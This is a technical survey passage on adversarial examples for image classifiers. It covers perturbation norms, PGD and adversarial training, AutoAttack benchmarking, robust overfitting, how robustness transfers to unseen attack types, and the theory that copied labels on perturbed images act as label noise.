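# Label and feature mismatch in adversarial examples, and why adversarial robustness fails to carry over to new attacks

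## Adversarial training and the labels it uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel colours in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now outputs "dog", often with high confidence. Researchers described this effect in neural networks more than a decade ago and have not eliminated it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) acknowledge at the start of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

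Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs, is the defence that has held up best. Each altered input usually keeps the label of the picture it came from, but researchers disagree about whether that label still fits. Models trained this way tend to withstand the attack they trained on but remain vulnerable to others, and researchers also disagree about whether poorly fitting labels have anything to do with this.

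### Measuring a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. The clean image is $x$, the perturbation is $\delta$, and the result is $x' = x + \delta$. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model as the set of all valid images within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. An adversarial example is any image in that set that the model misclassifies.

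A lot hangs on the choice of distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is its largest single change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes. Suppose an attacker raises one value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the other 3,070 alone. The $\ell_\infty$ size is 0.04, the $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$, and the $\ell_1$ size is 0.07. Here is that perturbation next to two others:

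| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, by 0.03 and −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Every value, by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value, by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual budgets are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Most research targets $\ell_\infty$. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 published robust models, and only 20 of them belonged to the $\ell_2$ track.

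Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ budget but has more than three times the permitted $\ell_2$ length. Changing one value by 0.5 just meets the $\ell_2$ limit but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, so training on one set leaves out parts of the other. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Adversarial Frontiers* about perturbations spread over the whole image and perturbations concentrated in a few places. A model can resist spread-out perturbations but be much weaker against concentrated ones, which the public benchmarks do not cover.

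### Finding a perturbation, and training against it

The attacker needs a quantity to push on, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as that certainty drains away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a perturbation that makes the loss large. It starts from a random point within the budget, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value, moves every value one step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. Then it repeats. In symbols, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget:

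$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. Take one colour value that stands at 100 on the familiar 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8, so that it may range from 92 to 108. Say the random start puts it at 103 and the step size is 2. If raising the value keeps raising the loss, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. All 3,072 values move like this at once.

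Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the form that nearly everyone now uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which picks the $\delta$ in $x' = x + \delta$. The minimum outside is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled examples $(x, y)$ from the data distribution. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so PGD is used to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues gave some evidence that the approximation is decent. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points for individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly. For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven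 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. This drop in clean accuracy has persisted, and Bunzel finds that the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ track average about 7.6 percentage points less clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

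The maximisation in the objective ranges over $\delta$ alone. It changes the input to raise the loss on $y$ as much as possible, but keeps $y$ fixed. The objective therefore relies on $y$ being the correct label for every image in the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues chose the set to capture perceptual similarity, which is a sensible reason to expect the label to stay correct, but this expectation fails if the budget is large enough. They note that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no label fits.

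A perturbation of 8/255 leaves an image recognizable, but *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that it can still shift the true class probabilities, while the label copied from the original image stays the same.

### How far apart two label distributions are

Making that claim precise requires treating a label as a probability distribution over classes. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and the clean picture is a cat. The perturbed picture inherits the clean picture's label, (1, 0), which puts all the probability on cat. Suppose also that the perturbation has made the picture a little ambiguous, so its true label distribution, $p(y|x')$, is (0.8, 0.2). The difference between the inherited label and the true distribution is a label mismatch, but not a label flip, because cat is still the most likely class.

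Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of classes. With finitely many classes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs ratios instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The KL divergence from the inherited label to the true distribution is $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. In the other direction it is infinite, because the inherited label gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs a fifth of the time. A soft label, which spreads the probability over several classes, keeps the divergence finite. With (0.9, 0.1) as the target, the total variation distance to the truth falls to 0.1 and the KL divergence from the truth falls to about 0.04.

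Dong and colleagues state their theorems in total variation, which never exceeds 1 and is easier to bound than KL divergence. KL divergence still matters because training minimizes it. Cross-entropy against a target distribution equals the KL divergence from the target to the model's prediction, plus a constant that the model cannot affect. A model trained on the label (1, 0) therefore has its lowest loss when it gives the first class a probability of 1, even if the true probability is 80%. Datasets contain no measurement of $p(y|x')$ for a perturbed image, so anyone who wants to correct the label has to estimate it first.

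### Why researchers test with a fixed suite of attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Salvatore and colleagues point out that any measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a stronger attack might exist. A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein identify PGD's fixed step size as one reason the attack can be weak. Another is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes when the model gives nearly all the probability to one class. Multiplying the model's raw outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate, which left PGD with little gradient information. Dividing the outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate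 estimate of the defence's robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that the user does not need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss unaffected by rescaling. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10% below the published figure. Every defence gets the same test, so the result does not depend on how hard its inventors tried to break it.

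AutoAttack was offered as a minimum test, and it misses some adversarial examples. On the leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, which puts it below the first entry's 73.71%. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and so ranks the 75.28% model as the most robust. RobustBench welcomes such tailored attacks as a complement to AutoAttack, but notes that they cannot be standardised. Scionis and colleagues also object to testing with a single perturbation budget. When they varied $\varepsilon$, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking. Errors of a couple of percentage points matter for papers that claim a one-point improvement, though they don't cast doubt on the broad progress since 2017.

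### Two different failures

People often conflate two problems when they discuss why adversarial training "fails to generalise". One is poor performance on new images under the same attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 model against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 and tracked its test error under PGD with the same budget. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. It also occurs with $\ell_2$ budgets, where the CIFAR-10 error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%, and it was far worse on ImageNet, where the $\ell_\infty$ error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Stopping training early was the best remedy they found, and by itself it let plain PGD training match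 TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4%.

The attack stays the same throughout that experiment. The other problem arises when the attacker switches to another norm or uses a larger budget. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) discuss this separately in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, where they call it generalisation to unseen attacks. They attribute it to adversarial training fixing the norm and $\varepsilon$ in advance. Mądry and colleagues had already seen a mild form of the problem. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3. Its robustness held up at every budget up to 0.3 and dropped sharply just above that.

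Reducing robust overfitting doesn't necessarily make a model more robust to unseen attacks. Early stopping selects the version of the model with the lowest error under the training attack, but that low error is not evidence of robustness to a different attack. A model could do equally well on training and test images under $\ell_\infty$ and fail on both under $\ell_1$. So even if wrong labels explain robust overfitting, as Dong and colleagues propose, the weakness against unseen attacks would still need explaining.

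### What "distribution mismatch" refers to

Papers on both problems appeal to a "distribution mismatch" or something close to it. The phrase has no single meaning in this literature, and it has stood for at least five things:

1. The inherited label differs from the true label distribution of the perturbed input, as Dong and colleagues hold.
2. The label conflicts with the input's non-robust features, the predictive but easily reversed patterns to which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples.
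3. The distribution of features that a model learns from a finite sample differs from the real one, which is how Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, account for adversarial examples.
4. The norm ball, meaning all the images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, does not line up with the categories that people use.
5. The features that a model computes under the training attack have a different distribution from those it computes under a new attack, a narrower relative of the point in *A Research Agenda* (2019) that attackers supply inputs from a distribution of their own.

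These five descriptions make different claims, and some of them conflict. Grosse and colleagues reason that an adversarial example made from an image of a cat still shows a cat, so the error is in what the model learned. On that view the inherited label would be correct, but Dong and colleagues' explanation depends on it being at least partly wrong.

Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, uses the statistical distinction between covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule $p(y|x)$ connecting inputs to labels stays the same, and concept shift, where the rule itself changes. In Liang's model, the attacker moves only the inputs, and each moved input takes its label from the rule at its new position. Standard adversarial training moves the input but keeps the old label. If $p(y|x)$ varies inside the norm ball, the copied labels follow a different rule from the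 true one, so copying them turns a covariate shift into a concept shift.

It is hard to determine whether $p(y|x)$ does vary, because the data determine it only where data occur, and a camera would not produce an adversarially perturbed image. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) deals with this by defining the ground truth as the label a human would give the image, with an extra label for nonsense. Under that definition, an inherited label is wrong if people would classify the perturbed image differently, and statistics from the clean dataset alone cannot establish whether they would.

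## How far robustness carries over to attacks not used in training

Adversarial training against one attack usually gives some protection against others. The amount of protection varies with the kind and size of the new attack, and with how researchers measure robustness.

In this section, an unseen attack is one outside the threat model used in training, not a new way of searching for perturbations within it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) similarly distinguishes its work on new threat models from earlier work that only changed the optimiser within the same $\ell_\infty$ threat model. When a better optimiser breaks a defence within its training budget, as AutoAttack did to several published defences, it shows that the earlier test was weak, not that robustness failed to transfer.

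### Training on one attack and testing on another

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained against five kinds of attack, each at six or seven sizes. These were the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, an attack that perturbs the image's JPEG encoding instead of its pixels, and an elastic attack, which shifts pixels along a smooth field so that the picture looks slightly warped. The researchers then tested every model against all 32 combinations of type and size.

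Elastic training transferred worst. Elastic training at size 4 or above generally raised accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered it against the other four types. Training against $\ell_2$ gave slightly lower accuracy on $\ell_\infty$ attacks than training against $\ell_\infty$, but higher accuracy on everything else.

A few months later Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this approach into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, with a score that allows for some attacks being harder than others. For an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

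$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the best accuracy that anyone in the study got by training against that same attack. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as these specialists. It isn't an accuracy. The specialists' accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ runs from 84.6% at size 1 down to 12.9% at size 32 and averages about 60%, so a score of 80 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 48%.

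The scores below all come from that study. Perturbation sizes for the three norms are on the 0–255 colour scale. For comparison, an undefended network scored 7.3 against $\ell_\infty$ and 17.2 against $\ell_2$.

| Training attack and size | Score on the training attack | Score on another attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 1 | 46.4 | 54.2 ($\ell_2$) |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4 | 72.1 | 73.6 ($\ell_2$) |
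| $\ell_\infty$, 32 | 88.1 | 41.9 ($\ell_2$) |
| $\ell_2$, 2,400 | 88.5 | 79.6 ($\ell_\infty$) |
| $\ell_1$, 306,000 | 87 | 59 ($\ell_\infty$) |
| Elastic, 2 | 68 | 37 ($\ell_\infty$) |
| Elastic, 8 | 91 | 31 ($\ell_\infty$) |

Robustness to modest $\ell_\infty$ perturbations carries over very well to $\ell_2$. When the training perturbations have size 4, the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ scores are almost equal. At size 32, the $\ell_\infty$ score is even higher, but the $\ell_2$ score drops by over 30 points. Clean accuracy also falls, from 83.9% to 70.8%. This explains some of the drop in the $\ell_2$ score but probably not all of it, since average accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack falls by about 21 points.

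The same pattern appeared when Kang and colleagues averaged the scores over six attacks that neither the $\ell_\infty$ nor the $\ell_2$ models had trained on: $\ell_1$, elastic, JPEG, and three that add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise. The undefended network averaged 14.0. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 4 raised the average to 42.3, but training at size 32 raised it only to 31.8. Someone who tested only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have preferred the model trained at size 32. The best $\ell_2$ model averaged 50.7, and adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to its training barely changed that.

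Transfer to larger sizes of the same attack is also limited. The model trained at $\ell_\infty$ size 1 got less than half of the specialists' total over sizes 1 to 32. (Confidence-calibrated training, which teaches a model to become less certain as perturbations grow, is one response to this.)

An $\ell_1$ attacker can concentrate the change in relatively few values, and robustness to these sparse changes only partly carried over to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Robustness from elastic training carried over least. Its $\ell_\infty$ score fell as its elastic score rose, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that a similar conflict between robustness to $\ell_\infty$ noise and robustness to spatial shifts is unavoidable in a simple two-class problem. But even the model trained on elastic attacks of size 8 scored four times as high against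 $\ell_\infty$ as the undefended network, and results described as poor transfer in this literature usually include some transfer.

### Why budgets in different norms are hard to compare

The sizes in the table can't be compared directly across attack types. Each image in this study has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Changing every value by 4 gives an $\ell_2$ size of $4 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 1{,}552$ and an $\ell_1$ size of about 602,000. An $\ell_1$ budget of 306,000 would allow a change of about 2 to every value, or a change from 0 to 255 in 1,200 values. Elastic sizes limit how far pixels move, so no formula converts them into the other sizes.

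Robustness may transfer between nearby norms partly because their perturbations overlap. The $\ell_2$ tests used sizes from 150 to 4,800. At the four smallest, up to 1,200, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each value by at most about 3. This is within the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4, so the model trained with that budget had seen similar perturbations. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 32 did far worse against $\ell_2$, even though its budget contains everything in the budget of 4. That model had also trained on smaller perturbations, since Kang and colleagues drew a size at random between 0 and the maximum at each training step. Training on the larger perturbations therefore did harm, and the rival accounts disagree about why.

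Since the sizes of different types of attack can't be converted into one another, Kang and colleagues proposed matching attacks by their effects. The smallest size should be one that a model can train against with little loss of accuracy. The largest should cut accuracy substantially even after training, or distort the image enough to confuse people. When they deliberately used badly matched ranges, the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results. The choice of range can also make a defence look better than it is. In the benchmark paper, an $\ell_2$-trained model seemed to withstand small elastic attacks but failed against large ones.

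However, matching by effect can involve perturbations large enough to confuse people. The original labels of those images may then no longer be right, and a model's prediction that differs from them may not be an error.

### Attacks outside the norms

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a much expanded version of the benchmark paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) built 19 attacks that no $\ell_p$ norm on pixels describes. Each attack has its own adjustable parameters, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the colours of polygons laid over the picture, and PGD searches over those parameters instead of over pixels. The main score is now the plain average of accuracies on eight of the attacks. A study with human participants checked that distortions at the main test size leave the pictures' content intact.

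On the full ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean images correctly but averaged 1.6% under the eight attacks. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 raised that average to 10.0%. The trained model had 38.9% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, so most of its robustness did not carry over to the eight attacks. Its accuracy was 23.9% against an overlay of wood-like rings, 11.8% against elastic warping, and only 0.7% against the polygons.

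An $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% across the eight attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline. Their results seem to support this less strongly than the average suggests, because nearly all of the $\ell_2$ model's lead comes from the JPEG attack, where it scored 39.7% and the $\ell_\infty$ model scored 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, both average about 10%. Two newer networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ at 4/255 scored 39.0% and 52.6% on JPEG, so $\ell_\infty$ training doesn't seem to make networks weak against JPEG in general. The earlier grid is better evidence for $\ell_2$ because it covers many sizes of each attack.

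Some networks did well on these attacks without adversarial training. DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from images without labels, averaged 27.7% accuracy, slightly more than the 25.8% of a smaller vision transformer trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, DINOv2 scored 15.3% and the smaller model 57.1%. The two models were also vulnerable to different attacks. DINOv2 scored 46.2% against the polygons, compared with 8.1% for the adversarially trained model, but only 14.3% against JPEG, compared with 52.6%.

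In the original benchmark, AugMix, which blends random alterations of each training image, had already raised ResNet-50's average score over the held-out attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy. DINOv2 also differs from the other networks in size and training data, so it isn't a controlled comparison. But these models weren't trained on attacked images with copied labels, and they still resist some attacks and not others, so wrong labels can't be the only reason for uneven robustness.

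### Averages, worst cases and weak attacks

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 0% against a tenth. Its average accuracy is 81%, but an attacker who can choose will always use the tenth. Union robustness, which counts an image as correct only if every attack on it fails, would be zero.

Actual defences come close to this example. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They scored each defence by dividing its accuracy on each attack by that of a small network trained on the same attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, from a model trained on three norms together. A model trained only on $\ell_2$, with a million synthetic images added, averaged 65.44. The best worst-case score was 3.30. Since the reference network can't exceed 100% accuracy, every defence got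 at most 3.3% right under its worst attack, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

That result is severe partly because some of the attacks were much stronger than usual. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks went up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and the $\ell_2$ attacks went up to five times the usual 0.5. The worst case mixes unfamiliar types of attack with very large ones, so 3.3% is not the accuracy to expect against an unseen attack of ordinary size.

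Spatial attacks were again the hardest to defend against. Averaged over strengths, the best score of any defence was 38.48 against elastic attacks and 50.35 against StAdv, another pixel-shifting attack. Dai and colleagues trained networks against perturbations limited by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features and meant to track human perception. As training went on, the average score rose while the worst-case score fell. Elastic attacks explain the fall, since the worst-case score rose for every other type of attack.

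If one attack in a union is so strong that no model can beat chance against it, every defence gets a very low union score and the other attacks hardly affect it. Dividing by a specialist's score reduces this problem but makes the result depend on how good the specialist is.

A benchmark built on weak attacks has the opposite problem, because it makes models look more broadly robust than they are. Dai and colleagues left global changes of hue, brightness and rotation out of their ranking because these are much easier to resist than attacks that recolour or move pixels individually. A poor search for adversarial examples also inflates measured robustness. *RobustBench* (2020) describes an earlier comparison that lacked some of the best attacks and in a few cases reported higher robustness than the defences' own inventors had. Measured robustness to elastic attacks, which warp the image, may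 also be too high, even in the low figures above, because Kang and colleagues were not confident that their optimiser had fully solved the search, even with 100 steps.

### Architecture, pre-training and optimisation

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead studied fine-tuning, where a network already trained on a large dataset is trained further on a small one. It tested 1,440 configurations, combining 40 pre-trained networks, two training losses, three fine-tuning schedules and six datasets, whose subjects included flowers, aircraft and satellite images of land. Every configuration was trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255.

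The paper then runs five tests on each model: clean images, common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow, and AutoAttack with budgets of 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 2 in $\ell_2$ and 75 in $\ell_1$. Only the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and corruption tests measure transfer, although the paper describes all five as unseen. The $\ell_\infty$ test uses the same budget as the training, and clean images involve no attack. The corruptions are also not chosen by an attacker searching for the worst case.

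The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets are also modest for images of this size. Spread evenly, an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 changes each value by about 1.3/255, well inside the training budget. These tests add concentrated changes, such as an $\ell_1$ attack that changes 75 of the 150,528 values from 0 to 1.

The paper ranks configurations by a Borda score, which awards points for a configuration's place on each of the 30 combinations of dataset and test. It also adds up the 30 accuracies to avoid relying on one measure. The configuration that came first on both was ConvNeXt-Base, a large convolutional network, with ordinary supervised pre-training on ImageNet-22k (a bigger version of ImageNet) and 50 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning. Its accuracies added up to 19.79, an average of 66%. On two of the datasets, the best configuration stayed above 80% on all five tests. So transfer can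 be good when the new budgets are modest and the network starts from strong features.

Four choices stood out:

- **Loss.** The winner used TRADES. With standard adversarial training, the same network's accuracies added up to 15.99.
- **Size.** Networks with 80 to 90 million parameters clearly beat smaller ones after 50 epochs.
- **Architecture.** Convolutional networks won on every dataset. Among small networks, hybrids of convolution and attention (the mechanism behind transformers) did best.
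- **Pre-training.** Networks that had already had adversarial training took the top places by Borda score when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth by Borda score and tenth by total accuracy.

TRADES applies the given label only to the clean image and penalises the model if its prediction changes on the perturbed one, so the perturbed image never directly receives the copied label. We can't tell from the totals whether this explains the improvement, because they include clean accuracy, and TRADES trains directly on clean images while the standard version in this study trains only on perturbed ones.

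The finding on size conflicts with MultiRobustBench, where robustness generally transferred better in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 than in the deeper ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Dai and colleagues suspected that the deeper networks overfit to the training attack. Large networks may also need pre-training before their size helps. The networks in MultiRobustBench had none, but neither study tests this explanation directly.

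*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also measured whether the models that did well on one test did well on the others. The average rank correlation between tests was about 0.80 across all configurations with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, and it was higher for large networks (0.85) than for small ones (0.61). These correlations compare only the order of the models, so a group of models could keep the same order on every test and still all lose most of their accuracy under $\ell_1$. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on common corruptions best and accuracy under $\ell_1$ attack worst, which is another sign that sparse changes are a separate problem.

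All the accuracies under attack in this study are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tested each image against only one of AutoAttack's four methods, rotating through the methods from one image to the next.

### A result from text

A similar pattern appears outside images. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) adversarially trained a spam filter based on BERT, an older language model, on a few attacks and compared it with a filter trained on the full set. The first filter came within 2.3 points of the second on held-out attacks of the same class as the training ones, and did slightly better on two. Its robustness was much weaker and uneven against other classes. The paper attributes one failure to an attack that alters text by a different mechanism from any training attack. The filter is a classifier with a narrow task, so these results are only indirect evidence about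 safety-trained language models.

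## The view that copied labels are wrong

An attack changes a picture of a cat to make it less like a cat, but adversarial training still labels the changed picture a cat with the same certainty as the original. Dong and colleagues argue that this fills the training set with wrong labels and so causes robust overfitting. A network that keeps fitting wrong labels does better on its training images and worse on new ones. The argument requires only that the attack make the true class slightly less probable for many training images.

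### From a small shift to a share of wrong labels

Dong and colleagues begin with an idealised attacker who knows the true label distribution and attacks that instead of a model. The attacker takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction in which the probability of the correct class, $p_y(x)$, falls fastest. If the slope there is $g$, the step lowers the probability by about $\varepsilon g$. Curvature can cancel part of this fall, but at most $\sigma_M\varepsilon^2/2$, where $\sigma_M$ is the largest curvature within the budget. The proof counts half of what remains towards the total variation distance (TV):

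$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(y|x),\,p(y|x')\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(\varepsilon g - \tfrac12\sigma_M\varepsilon^2\right)$$

With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a slope of 0.4 and a curvature of at most 0.4, the probability of "cat" falls by at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the bound is 0.075. (This is cautious. Total variation distance is never smaller than the change in any single class's probability, so the real distance is at least 0.15.)

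Nobody knows the slope for a real photograph, so the lemma replaces it with a measure of how ambiguous the clean picture is. At an image whose true class has probability 1, the probability is at a peak and its slope is zero. If the curvature is at least $\sigma_m$ everywhere, the slope grows with distance from the peak. If the probability also changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the image $x$ must be at least $(1-p_y(x))/L$ away from the peak. The slope at $x$ is then at least $\sigma_m(1-p_y(x))/L$, which gives

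$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(y|x),\,p(y|x')\big) \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)}{2L} - \frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

A second lemma converts this distance into a share of wrong labels. If each image's true label is drawn at random from its true distribution, the expected share of images whose assigned label differs from the drawn one is at least the total variation distance between the distributions of assigned and true labels. In a training set of $N$ images, the share could fall below this bound by chance, but with probability $1-\delta$ by no more than $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2N}$. For 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 0.6 percentage points.

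The main theorem combines the two lemmas. It assumes that the clean labels contain no errors, and it defines the quality $q$ of a dataset as the average true probability of the assigned labels. The share of wrong labels $p_e$ after the attack then satisfies

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,(1-q)}{2L} - \frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The guaranteed noise falls as data quality rises. It grows with the perturbation radius until $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$, after which the squared term makes the bound fall. The actual noise could keep growing, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

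Dong and colleagues illustrate the effect with a training set of identical images. Suppose there are ten classes and each clean image belongs to its class with certainty. The attack moves 0.1 of the probability to the other nine classes, about 0.011 each, and leaves 0.9 on the correct class. The total variation distance is ½(0.1 + 9 × 0.011) = 0.1, so about 10% of the copied labels are wrong, or 500 in a set of 5,000 images, even though each image's label is still its most likely class.

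Copied labels are wrong in a different way from ordinary label noise. With ordinary noise, one image in ten would have a label that contradicts its neighbours, and a network could fit those labels only by memorising them. In the example, every copy has the same label, so a network can fit the whole set without memorising anything if it always gives the same answer. It would, however, be overconfident. Copied labels are more like ordinary noise near a boundary between classes, where attacked cats that look somewhat like dogs end up among attacked dogs that look somewhat like cats, with conflicting labels.

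### Overfitting on a frozen training set

In normal adversarial training, the perturbations change along with the network, and this change might cause overfitting. To rule that out, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with an adversarially trained network, kept the perturbed images fixed with their original labels, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. With perturbations of 16/255, twice the usual budget, the new network clearly overfitted. Training on the unperturbed images didn't cause overfitting, and neither did training on images with Gaussian noise, even at a radius of 80/255, which the researchers chose to make the test error comparable.

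So the kind of perturbation matters as well as its size. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Unlike random noise, an adversarial perturbation also adds patterns that networks use to tell classes apart, and a network could overfit to those patterns even if every label were correct.

In further experiments, robust overfitting depended on the perturbation radius and data quality as the theorem predicts, and it disappeared when the radius was small or the quality was high. Dong and colleagues measured quality by the probability that an ensemble of adversarially trained networks gave to the assigned label. "High-quality" images were therefore the ones that were easy for networks to classify, so an explanation based on hard examples would predict the same result.

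In ordinary training, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. This pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, often requires many wrong labels. Rice and colleagues had found that double descent could not explain robust overfitting. But when Dong and colleagues trained a fairly large network for much longer than usual with a constant learning rate, its test error under attack began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only overfitted and a small one improved throughout, which matches ordinary training on noisy labels. This suggests that wrong labels play a part, but other causes might produce the same curve. The second descent didn't appear within 1,000 epochs when the learning rate was cut in steps, perhaps because the rate became too small.

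### Replacing the copied labels

If copied labels cause the overfitting, better labels should reduce it. Dong and colleagues take theirs from a self-teacher, a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. They divide the teacher's raw outputs $z$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities, and then mix in some of the copied label:

$$\text{target} = \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{copied label}$$

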